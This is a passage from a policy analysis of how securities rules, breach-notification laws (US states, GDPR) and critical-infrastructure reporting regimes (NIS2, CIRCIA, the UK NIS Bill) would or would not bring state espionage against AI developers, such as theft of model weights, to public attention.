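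Six of the 26 companies identified the attacker by name or type. Three of them suspected a foreign state, but one later amended its filing to blame a criminal group. The other two were Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). F5 reported a third case of state espionage in October 2025, so at least three of the 49 original filings, or about 6 per cent, concern state espionage. The true share could be higher, because most companies do not identify the attacker. edgar.tools found only one filing among its 71 that named a specific group.

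### Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

In January 2024, Microsoft and HPE each reported that Russian state hackers had been reading their employees' email. Both companies identified the group as Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear or Nobelium.

The hackers got into Microsoft in late November 2023 through an old test account, using a password spray, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The test account's permissions then let them into a very small percentage of Microsoft's email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal teams. Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after they got in, and removed their access to the email accounts around January 13. Its investigators concluded that the hackers had first searched for what Microsoft knew about their own group, Midnight Blizzard.

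Microsoft filed under Item 1.05 on January 19, four business days after it detected the intrusion. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), the company told investors that the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it had "not yet determined" whether a material impact on its finances was reasonably likely. In a blog post attached to the filing, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the intruders had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

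Microsoft updated part of that assessment on March 8 in an amendment, *Form 8-K/A*. It reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying to use passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft by email. The attack was still going on, and some of the hackers' activity, such as password sprays, had grown as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft repeated that the attack had not materially affected its operations, and it still had not determined that a material effect on its finances was reasonably likely.

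HPE had taken much longer to find its intruders. On December 12, 2023, it received notice that Midnight Blizzard had got into its cloud-based email. It concluded that the group had been taking data since May from a small percentage of mailboxes, including those of staff in cybersecurity and sales. HPE filed under Item 1.05 on January 24, 2024, which was 43 days after the notice and about eight months after the thefts began.

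Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Form 8-K* (2024) also disclosed an earlier incident. In June 2023, HPE had received another notice, about the theft of a limited number of files from SharePoint, a system for storing and sharing documents. It had investigated with outside experts, taken steps to remove the intruders and decided that the theft had no material impact. By the time of the filing, it believed this theft was probably related to the email theft. HPE reported that the email theft had not materially affected its operations, and it had not determined that a material effect on its finances was reasonably likely.

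The June 2023 theft is an unusually clear example of espionage that a company detected but did not disclose to investors at the time. HPE judged the theft immaterial, and investors learned of it seven months later only because the company found a related intrusion. If the hackers had left after taking the SharePoint files, the theft might never have become public.

### Did the rule bring the espionage into the open?

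The rule seems to have had some effect. HPE did not report an incident to investors in June 2023, before the rule existed, but it reported a related one in January 2024, five weeks after the rule took effect. Microsoft filed four business days after detecting its intrusion, which suggests that it had the new deadline in mind. Both companies filed under the new item for material incidents, although they could have used Item 8.01 or published only a blog post.

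But the later HPE incident was more serious than the earlier one. By January 2024, HPE knew that the hackers had been reading email for months and that its earlier attempt to remove them had probably failed. It might have disclosed this under the old guidance too. Microsoft also had other reasons to disclose. It was telling the employees whose email the hackers had read and notifying regulators about access to personal information, so the news could have come out anyway. HPE filed five days after Microsoft reported an attack by the same group, which may have made it harder for HPE to justify staying silent.

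Neither company stated that its incident was material. That fits the pattern of early filings by cautious companies unsure how the SEC would apply its rule. They had reason to worry about enforcement, because in October 2023 the SEC had sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security over how they had described the company's security to investors. The pressure probably eased later, because the staff statement gave companies in the same position a different item to use and, according to compliancehub.wiki, the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing by May 2026.

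Caution under a new rule probably better explains the use of Item 1.05, though the rule may still have led HPE to disclose an intrusion it would otherwise have kept private. The SEC's staff has since advised against filing under Item 1.05 in these circumstances. A company that made the same discovery today could first decide whether the incident was material, and file nothing if it concluded that it was not.

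F5's filing is stronger evidence that the rule can prompt disclosure, because the company reported the theft of source code after the staff statement, when companies had less reason to use Item 1.05 as a precaution. But F5 also had another reason to disclose the theft, since it had to warn the customers who run its code. Debevoise and edgar.tools identify no new Item 1.05 case between HPE's filing in January 2024 and F5's in October 2025 that the victim continued to attribute to a state.

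Share prices moved differently after these disclosures. According to edgar.tools, F5's shares fell by 13.2 per cent in the five trading days after its filing, and HPE's fell by 1.4 per cent. Microsoft's rose by 1.8 per cent after it disclosed that the hackers had reached its source code. Other news can move a company's shares, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the filings. They are consistent with the argument that the theft of code may matter little to investors in a company as large and varied as Microsoft.

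### Few filings among thousands of companies

The 49 original filings amount to about 20 a year, or one for every 370 of the roughly 7,300 domestic companies under the rule. Including reports under other items raises the rate, but not by much. Dolphin and colleagues' figures imply roughly 145 incident filings since the rule took effect, or about 58 a year. That is one a year for every 167 of the 9,669 organisations in their group, which is larger because it covers everyone who filed a Form 8-K over four and a half years, including trusts and organisations that have issued only debt.

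Even the broader search misses some disclosures. Hunton points out that companies have also described incidents in their quarterly and annual reports without filing a Form 8-K.

Dolphin and colleagues' total covers only what companies chose or had to report, so it does not measure how many intrusions they detected. The study cited to the SEC in 2022 found that fewer than 1 per cent of breaches were material, which allows a very rough estimate. If all 49 original filings concerned material incidents, and companies reported every material incident, companies would have had at least 4,900 breaches in two and a half years. But only about a third of the companies in Debevoise's sample identified a material impact, and applying that share to the 49 filings reduces the estimate to about 1,700. Both figures depend on the study's definition of a breach and assume that companies judged materiality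 by the same standard as the study.

These estimates suggest that filings cover only a small part of the incidents that companies know about. They do not show that companies are breaking the rule, since it exempts immaterial incidents, and they cannot show how many intrusions companies fail to detect. HPE's filings between June 2023 and January 2024 showed no sign of the SharePoint theft, so an outsider could not have told from them whether HPE had detected a theft, missed one, or never been breached.

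The same uncertainty applies to the listed companies that build advanced AI. Microsoft appears in edgar.tools' list, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta do not, and neither does Nvidia, which designs the chips many AI developers use.

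## Breach laws triggered by personal data

A privately owned AI developer that has no duties under the SEC rule must still follow breach-notification laws, which cover almost any business that holds people's personal data. Whether the company must report a breach under these laws depends on whose information the intruder took and what a criminal could do with it, not on the value of the company's research.

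### What triggers a notice in the United States

Every US state has its own breach law. California passed the first in 2002, and Alabama and South Dakota passed the last in 2018. Dempsey explains in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* that lawmakers mainly wanted to warn people about identity theft and financial fraud. They therefore listed the data that criminals need for those crimes, and these lists are narrower than the definitions of personal information in newer privacy laws.

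California's breach law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to notify California residents if it reasonably believes that an intruder has acquired their names together with certain other data. That data includes social security and passport numbers, medical and health insurance information, genetic data, biometric data such as fingerprints, and bank or card numbers stolen with any code needed to use them. The company must also notify residents if it reasonably believes that the intruder acquired a username or email address together with a password or security answer that opens an account.

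Most states exempt encrypted data as long as the intruder did not get the key. About 30 states also have some version of an exemption for breaches that are unlikely to harm anyone, according to Captain Compliance's *U.S. State Breach Notification Resource*. Alabama requires a notice only if substantial harm is reasonably likely, as the *US State Data Breach Notification Chart* shows. Under Alaska's version, described in Justia's *Security Breach Notification Laws*, a company can skip the notice if it investigates, finds no reasonable likelihood of harm and tells the attorney general in writing. The state then knows about the breach, but the people affected may not. California has no exemption for low risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

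### Deadlines and public registers

Until 2026, California required companies to notify people "without unreasonable delay" but set no number of days. In its analysis of the bill that changed this, *SB 446* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that companies reported many breaches more than a year after an intruder first reached the data. The new law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*. Companies now have 30 calendar days from discovering a breach, or being told of it, to notify the people affected. If more than 500 Californians must be notified, the company must send a sample copy of the notice to the state's attorney general within another 15 days.

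This deadline starts earlier than the SEC's, which starts when the company decides that an incident is material. But California lets companies take longer if the police ask for a delay, or if the companies need time to determine the scope of the breach and secure their systems.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts 20 states with fixed deadlines of 30 to 60 days. The number is probably at least 22, because Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, also give deadlines for Maine and Maryland. The other states use wording without a fixed deadline, as California's law used to.

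A notice to individuals does not always create a public record. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 36 states require companies to notify the attorney general or another state agency of at least some breaches, and that 21 publish the information on searchable public websites. Avanzi and colleagues identified 17 states that published breaches in June 2023: California, Delaware, Hawaii, Indiana, Iowa, Maine, Maryland, Montana, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Oregon, Texas, Vermont, Washington and Wisconsin.

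The thresholds for notifying the attorney general vary too. Digital Watch's *IAPP updates US state breach notification resource as legal differences persist* reports that North Dakota and Oregon set theirs at 250 residents and many other states at 1,000, while Connecticut and New York require notice of breaches of any size. Maine also has no minimum. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists a breach at Plaid, a financial services company in San Francisco, that affected 294 people, only four of them in Maine. The breach was too small to require a notice to California's attorney general, but it is public on Maine's website. A company with customers across the country therefore has little chance of keeping a breach of listed data off every public register.

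### The European rule

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more data than the state laws but leads to less public disclosure. It protects any information about an identifiable person, so an email address can count even without a password. It also covers unauthorised access, whereas California's test is whether the intruder acquired the data.

*The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of risk. If a breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, the company can keep it private. Otherwise, the company must notify the national data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach where feasible, and can send details later. It must also notify the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, for example by exposing health records.

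The GDPR requires companies to keep internal records of every personal-data breach, even those they don't report. Regulators can inspect these records and can fine a company up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide revenue for failing to keep them. The records therefore provide some evidence of undisclosed breaches, although outsiders cannot normally see it.

Most European countries have no public register of the breach notices that authorities receive under the GDPR. Dutch, German and British authorities together received about 38,600 notices in the law's first eight months, according to figures that Australia's privacy regulator collected. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues want authorities to publish more about these breaches so that researchers can study the threats. Until they do, the notices are mostly confidential, and the public usually learns of a breach only if the company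 announces it or someone who was personally notified talks about it.

The duty can apply to small incidents, even when no outside attacker is involved. On March 20, 2023, a software bug exposed the chat histories and payment information of some ChatGPT subscribers. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that OpenAI should have notified it because the bug had affected 440 users in Italy.

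### Why stolen research falls outside

No state's list of covered data includes model weights, source code or research plans, and stealing them does not normally expose personal information. The theft alone therefore does not require notice under these laws, however much it harms the company or helps a foreign government. OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 intrusion into the company's messaging system from the public partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

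The table applies the two sets of rules to several possible thefts.

| What the intruder took | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code or research plans only | No notice | Normally no notice |
| Customers' names and email addresses | No notice | Authority, unless risk is unlikely |
| Customers' email addresses and working passwords | Customers | Authority, and customers if risk is high |
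| Employees' names and social security numbers | Employees | Authority, and employees if risk is high |
| Well-encrypted customer records, without the key | No notice | Normally no notice |

The first row may have exceptions. Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, so a European authority might argue that some weights contain personal data. Even then, the company would have to report the theft only if it put the people whose details were in the weights at risk. Training data and customers' conversations are more likely to count as personal data, because they can contain names and medical details.

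An incident that OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 shows how the theft of much less sensitive information can become public. Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, discovered on November 9 that an attacker had copied some of its data. It gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. The next day, OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) and began notifying users.

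The dataset contained users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers, browsers and operating systems. It contained no passwords, payment details or conversations, and the attacker had not entered OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI warned users that criminals could use the information to write convincing fake messages. In December, it added that the incident had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

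California's law probably did not require this notice, because the attacker took email addresses without passwords. The GDPR is more likely to have applied to any European users in the dataset. OpenAI would have had to notify the authorities unless the breach was unlikely to put those users at risk, and its own warning about fake messages suggests there was some risk. But the GDPR would have required notices to the users themselves only if the risk was high. OpenAI cited its commitment to transparency and did not mention a legal duty. It may have gone further than the law required, or decided that notifying everyone was simpler than working out which users were entitled to a notice.

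A California resident filed a proposed class action against OpenAI and Mixpanel on December 1, five days after the announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). The plaintiff dropped the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026). Still, a company deciding whether to disclose a breach voluntarily has to consider that it may be sued within a week.

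Companies sometimes disclose incidents that involve no customer data. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes a 2026 attack that affected the digital keys OpenAI uses to prove that its apps are genuine. Customers' passwords were safe, but OpenAI had to replace the keys, and Mac users had to update their apps by June 12 to keep them working. OpenAI would have found it hard to ask users to update without explaining why. F5 had a similar reason to disclose the theft of its source code.

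### How the law changes the count

Because companies report mainly what the law requires, differences between laws can look like differences in crime. Indiana requires companies to report breaches of any size, while Washington sets a threshold of 500 residents. Avanzi and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of the breaches on Indiana's public list affected more than 500 of the state's residents, compared with 90 per cent in Washington, a state of similar size. Under a threshold like Washington's, companies would not have had to report about nine in ten of the breaches on Indiana's list.

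Avanzi and colleagues studied whether breaches had become more common. They used official lists from eight states that publish the dates on which breaches began: California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. Databases that collect cases from news stories and many states make this hard to measure, because the number of cases also grows when a state passes a law or journalists pay more attention. The study covered breaches from 2012 to 2021, though most states' data started later, and left out the years before companies had to notify the attorney general. Each state was analysed separately, with up to three size groups per state.

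As in other databases, many recent breaches were still missing from the lists. To estimate how many, the researchers arranged the reports in a table with a row for each quarter in which breaches occurred and a column for each quarter of delay before companies reported them. In the basic version of their model, the expected number of reports in row *i* and column *j* is

*x*ᵢ × *y*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ is the number of breaches from that quarter that companies will eventually report, and *y*ⱼ is the share they report after that delay. The shares add up to 1.

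Suppose companies have reported 60 breaches from a recent quarter, and they usually report 40 per cent of a quarter's breaches by this stage. The eventual total should be about 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. But if companies have become slower and now report only 30 per cent by this stage, the total should be about 200. These numbers are invented, but the researchers extended the basic model to avoid this kind of error, by letting the pattern of delays change over time. The extended version is a generalised additive model, which can fit smooth curves.

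Delays grew in California, Indiana and Maine after 2017. Companies took two quarters to report 65 per cent of the large California breaches that began in early 2012, but took three quarters to report the same share of those that began in late 2021. Across all eight states, the share of breaches that companies reported in the same quarter fell from more than 30 per cent in 2017 to less than 15 per cent in 2021. In the raw counts, breaches appeared to become less common after 2020. Once the researchers added the estimated missing reports, the number was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

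The study cannot show whether companies were taking longer to detect breaches or longer to report them, because most states do not publish the date of discovery. It also counts an attack several times if the attack affects several companies. For example, when hackers broke into a booking system run by the travel company Sabre in 2017, Sabre's business customers had to file their own reports.

The model estimates only the breaches that companies will eventually report. The researchers define "reporting propensity" as the ratio of reported breaches to all breaches, which for a public register is close to *d* × *p*. They assume that this ratio stayed roughly constant within each state, but they do not measure it. Their table omits breaches that nobody detects or that no law requires a company to report.

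### Australia before and after mandatory reporting

Since February 22, 2018, Australia has required breaches of personal information to be reported if they are likely to cause serious harm. In its *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, compares the notices it received before and after that date.

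| Year to March 31 | Voluntary notices | Mandatory notices | Total compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 159 | Left out of the comparison | 159 |
| 2019 | 168 | 964 | 1,132 |

The OAIC received about seven times as many notices as before, an increase of 612 per cent. It describes the increase as 712 per cent, and Avanzi and colleagues repeat that figure, but 712 per cent is the new total as a percentage of the old one.

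The number of breaches almost certainly did not increase sevenfold. The OAIC received 63 mandatory notices in the first five weeks or so and 242 in the next quarter, and the quarterly number then stayed between 215 and 262. An increase in attacks would be unlikely to start when a law took effect and then level off immediately. Human error also caused 35 per cent of the breaches in the first full year, and there is no reason to think that mistakes such as sending letters to the wrong people suddenly became far more common. The OAIC attributes the rise in notices to greater awareness of the duty to report and better compliance with it. Notices have since grown much more slowly, to 1,205 in 2025, according to the OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. That is 25 per cent more than in the first full year, about seven years earlier.

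If organisations had as many breaches before the law as after it, and detected the same share of them, they were voluntarily reporting only about one in seven (159 ÷ 1,132) of the breaches they would have reported under the law. The share could have been higher, because the law also required organisations to assess suspected breaches, which may have led them to find more. Still, the figures suggest that most organisations will not report a breach voluntarily. An AI company that loses only research is in much the same position as an Australian company before 2018.

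The Australian figures count reports to a regulator, the OAIC, not public disclosures, and the OAIC generally cannot publish the names of the organisations that report. Many breaches still became public because organisations had to notify the people affected and the press took an interest, but the number of public cases did not necessarily grow sevenfold.

### Spies who also take personal data

These laws arguably expose more espionage than their wording suggests, because spies often take personal data along with what they came for. Microsoft, for example, notified regulators about access to personal information after Russian hackers read its employees' email. The argument is strongest under the GDPR, since almost any mailbox contains names and addresses. A company with European staff or customers would often have to report such an intrusion to an authority, unless it could show the risk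 was low. But the report would normally stay confidential.

State laws are more likely to produce a public record, but less likely to apply. A human resources mailbox probably contains Social Security numbers, while a researcher's may contain none of the types of data the laws cover. In states with a harm exemption, the company could also argue that a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to use the data for identity theft.

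The breach may also affect few people. Suppose a spy copies the mailboxes of 40 researchers and gets tax forms belonging to 30 of them, all California residents. The company has to notify those 30 people, but it does not have to send a copy of the notice to California's attorney general, because the threshold is 500 residents. If one of the 30 lived in Maine instead, the company would also have to notify Maine's attorney general, and the breach could appear on a public register.

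Readers of a public breach register might not recognise an incident as espionage. California requires a notice to list the types of personal information involved and to describe the incident in general terms, if the company can determine what happened. The company does not have to identify the attacker or list any stolen research. Some espionage against AI companies could therefore already appear on public registers as ordinary theft of employee records.

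The case for requiring notice is weakest when a spy copies only model weights or code. A code repository usually contains programmers' names and work email addresses, which are personal data under the GDPR, but a company could reasonably decide that exposing them poses little risk. A server that stores only weights may contain no personal data at all, so the theft of weights, which would matter most to an AI developer, is one of the least likely to trigger a notice.

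## Incident reports that go to authorities and stay confidential

Governments also require some companies to report intrusions that involve no personal data. These rules aim to protect services that a country depends on, so the reports go to a regulator or security agency that can help the victim and warn others. The agency normally keeps them confidential. The EU's rules cover the theft of trade secrets at some technology companies, so a European authority could know about espionage that investors and customers have never heard of.

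### The reporting timetable under NIS2

The European Union adopted NIS2 in December 2022 to replace the directive behind Britain's NIS Regulations. NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. They must report any "significant incident". According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a loss of confidentiality can count as an incident, as can a loss of service.

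Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it causes or is capable of causing severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. A company that removes an intruder before any harm occurs may therefore still have to report the intrusion.

A company that becomes aware of a significant incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 2, 2026, has 24 hours to send an early warning, in which it states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with an initial assessment of the severity and impact and, if available, technical traces that could help others spot the same attacker. The final report is due a month after the notification, so by April 5, and must describe the incident in detail, including its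 likely cause. If the incident is still going on then, the company sends a progress report instead, and a final report within a month of dealing with it.

The public may learn nothing from these reports. After consulting the company, an authority can announce an incident, or order the company to do so, if publicity is necessary to prevent or handle a significant incident or is otherwise in the public interest. The public-interest ground is broad enough to cover the theft of model weights, but the authority is not required to use it, and an agency still watching a foreign spy has good reason not to. Companies must also tell customers, where appropriate, about incidents likely to harm the service, but the theft of research would not usually harm it.

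Every three months, each country sends ENISA anonymised totals of the incidents reported to it. ENISA passes its findings to groups of national officials and incident responders every six months. Article 23 does not require anyone to publish the totals.

### When stolen trade secrets count

Words such as "severe" and "considerable" leave a lot to a company's judgement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies which incidents are significant for several kinds of digital business. Some of its thresholds depend on the type of service.

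| Service | Complete outage | Limited availability | Malicious compromise of service data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing and managed IT services | More than 30 minutes | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour | Any |
| Data centres | Any | More than an hour | Any |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller | Same number of users, with no minimum time | Any |

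For all these businesses, an incident is also significant if it causes, or could cause, a death, considerable damage to someone's health, or the removal of the company's own trade secrets. ENISA's *Implementing Regulation* confirms that the theft of trade secrets is reportable even if no service failed and no customer suffered.

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased model weights, source code and training methods would normally qualify. Because the regulation includes incidents that are "capable of causing" the theft of trade secrets, a company may have to report an intrusion into its research servers even if it can't prove that anything was copied. This rule suits espionage much better than the SEC's materiality test, under which a company may not have to disclose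 an intrusion if its investors would not care about it.

The trade secrets must belong to the company that was breached, which would not be the case if a spy took an AI developer's weights from a cloud provider's servers. The provider would probably still have to report the theft, because any malicious compromise of data related to its cloud service counts as significant, however few users it affects.

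A quiet theft could also cross the financial threshold, which is a direct loss of €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For any company with a turnover above €10 million, that is €500,000. The Commission counts forensic work, legal advice and staff overtime towards the loss, so the cost of a long investigation could exceed the threshold by itself.

The reporting deadlines start once the company has assessed a suspicious event and has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. Investigators who find an unexplained login on a research server may need weeks to reach that certainty.

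### Which AI companies are covered

The regulation does not list AI developers among the types of business it covers, so coverage depends on what else a company does. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are covered for the cloud computing they sell in Europe, Google also for its search engine, and Meta for its social networks.

The position of a specialised developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic is less clear. NIS2 defines cloud computing as remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its introductory text includes software sold as a service. A company that sells access to its models over the internet arguably fits. NIS2 also covers research organisations, which it defines as bodies whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. But the regulation's criterion on trade secrets does not apply to research organisations, so a developer covered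 only as a research organisation would have to decide under the general test whether the theft had caused, or could cause, severe financial loss.

For a US cloud company with several EU offices, the responsible country is the one where it mainly makes its decisions about cybersecurity risk. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, the responsible country is the one where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most EU employees. A company with no EU office must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services.

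NIS2 may have a further gap for American companies. Many operate in Europe through a subsidiary, while the parent company owns the research and keeps it in the United States. If NIS2 covers the subsidiary rather than the parent, the subsidiary's lawyers could argue that the stolen secrets were not its own. Whether that argument would succeed probably depends on which company provides the European service.

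The Commission's thresholds are directly binding across the EU, but the duty to report comes from a directive, which each country had to write into its own law by October 17, 2024. Until a country does so, its authorities may be unable to enforce the duty. In May 2025, the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states, including Ireland, France and Germany, for failing to show that they had fully written the directive into law. Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

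In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify EU digital rules. It would let companies report under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws through a single portal run by ENISA. The portal would reduce paperwork but would not make the reports public. The proposal would also require companies to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would give companies 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Companies would then report fewer cases of spies reading researchers' email, even confidentially. The omnibus needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and it had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

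### The American rule that has not arrived

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline had raised concern about the government's reliance on voluntary reports. CIRCIA will require companies in critical sectors to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

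These duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. It published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. CISA sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review was still pending on November 10, and the rule had apparently not appeared by early December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

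The 2024 proposal would have covered more espionage than a test based on disruption, because it included incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality. It applied to most larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology. A large AI developer could therefore have had to report a theft of weights, even if it was privately owned and had no duties under the SEC rule.

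The final rule may be narrower than the proposal. Many comments asked for a smaller scope and a lighter burden, according to Mascellino. The text under review is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but companies can still lobby officials about which organisations and incidents it should cover. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

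Even a broad rule would add few named cases to the public record, because CIRCIA exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and limits their use in lawsuits and enforcement. Companies that report voluntarily today can get similar protection from disclosure under a separate CISA programme. But CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymised, aggregated findings every quarter, which could eventually give outsiders some idea of how many incidents the government knows about.

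Some AI companies may have to report breaches confidentially under another rule sooner. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a planned US rule that would give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive government information. The rule could cover AI developers that sell to the government, but they would not have to report a breach that involved only their own research.

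### Britain's narrower test

Britain left the EU before NIS2 and still uses the 2018 NIS Regulations, which mostly base reporting on whether an incident significantly affected the continuity of a service. Regulators set the thresholds in terms of immediate harm to the public. English health services must report an incident that causes any excess deaths or casualties, or puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. A digital service must report an outage of more than 750,000 user-hours, or damage of more than £850,000 to at least one UK user.

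A company may therefore have to report a short outage that inconveniences many customers, but not the theft of its most valuable research. Changing the user-hours threshold would not alter this, because the theft causes no outage.

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on November 12, 2025. It would extend the rules to data centres, managed IT service providers and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Companies would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and copy both to GCHQ at the same time. The definition of an incident would include events capable of causing harm, as well as those that do. One aim is to give the government better data on attacks, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*.

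The first version still focused on harm to the people who use a service. To decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, a company would have considered whether it compromised data relating to "users of" the service. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the government has since proposed deleting "users of", so a company would have to consider any compromised data relating to the service. That would seem to include weights used to run a regulated service, but it might not include a research memo about an unreleased model.

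But the Bill may not cover AI developers at all. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service, to find out whether the existing wording includes large language models. The government has defended a narrow scope. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister explains that the rules focus on essential services whose failure would pose an imminent threat to life. An AI developer's research department does not obviously fit that description, although its data centre might.

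Another amendment, from Baroness Harding, would require companies to send a final report after a month, as under NIS2. One from Baroness Neville-Jones would limit incidents to events "likely" to cause harm, which would exclude some intrusions that the company stopped early. On October 19, 2026, the government proposed a further amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details.

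The House of Commons has passed the Bill and sent the House of Lords a version dated June 17, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Bill had apparently not become law by early December, so the 2018 test still applied.

### What British regulators received

The best evidence on what a disruption test captures comes from the freedom-of-information requests that Ali and Hicks sent to British authorities about 2024. GCHQ's own National Cyber Security Centre funded the study. The 22 requests produced the following picture:

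| Regulator's area | All NIS reports | Cybersecurity reports | What was released about the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 | Five from one supplier's breach, an infected website, and an attempt to obtain passwords |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 | None was a direct attack on the organisation |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 | Refused |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 | Refused on national security grounds |
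| Health, England | 6 | 5 | All ransomware |
| Digital services | 5 | 2 | Attackers exploited software flaws |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 | Both flooded a service with traffic |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 | None |
| Energy; water in Scotland | 0 | 0 | None |
| Total | 103 | 30 | |

Authorities described the attack, at least in part, in 16 of the 30 cybersecurity cases, and did not identify any of those 16 as espionage. Spies could be behind a few of them, since they also exploit software flaws and steal passwords. They could also be behind some of the six water and transport cases that regulators refused to describe. But the descriptions mostly fit crime or disruption, as one would expect from the test. Ali and Hicks estimate that ransomware accounted for 83 to 92 per cent of the reportable attacks on British health services.

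The mix of attacks looks different when security agencies choose what to publish. Ali and Hicks classed five of the 14 real attacks in the 2024 advisories from CISA and its allies as espionage, the same number as ransomware. In four of the five espionage cases the attackers got in mainly by exploiting software flaws, while in four of the five ransomware cases they used phishing or stolen logins. One of the espionage cases is debatable because the agencies believed the attacker, a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure rather than gather intelligence. This small selection can't show the true share of espionage, but it shows that governments know of spying that would not have been reported to them under a disruption test.

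The gap between the 30 reports and the 89 serious incidents recorded by the National Cyber Security Centre is only a rough measure of what the NIS rules miss, partly because the 30 reports cover fewer than 30 attacks. Eight came from Northern Ireland, and none of those involved a direct attack on the organisation. Another five concerned the same breach at the Scottish supplier, so counting it once leaves 18. Ofcom, the communications regulator, received two reports about cybersecurity that year but only one mandatory report, so at least one of the 18 was voluntary. That leaves at most 17 separate attacks that operators had to report, or about a fifth of the Centre's 89.

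The number of serious incidents recorded by the Centre rose to 204 the following year, although the total it handled barely changed, from 430 to 429. Ali and Hicks take the rise as a sign that the true gap is probably larger. They may be right, but they have no NIS figures for the same year, and regulators could have received more reports too.

### Should the reports stay confidential?

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell the authorities more if they do not fear publicity. Ali and Hicks cite research recommending confidentiality and protection from punishment as ways to build trust in incident reporting. For the same reason, NIS2 provides that reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability.

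The British data offer some support. Besides the 103 reports in the table, authorities received 59 about incidents below the legal thresholds, 48 of them in English health services. Three of Ofcom's four reports were also voluntary. So organisations sometimes report more than they must when the report stays private. But many of these were public bodies with no share price or competitors, so they had less to lose from a leak than an AI company would. Some may also have reported only because they were unsure whether a threshold applied.

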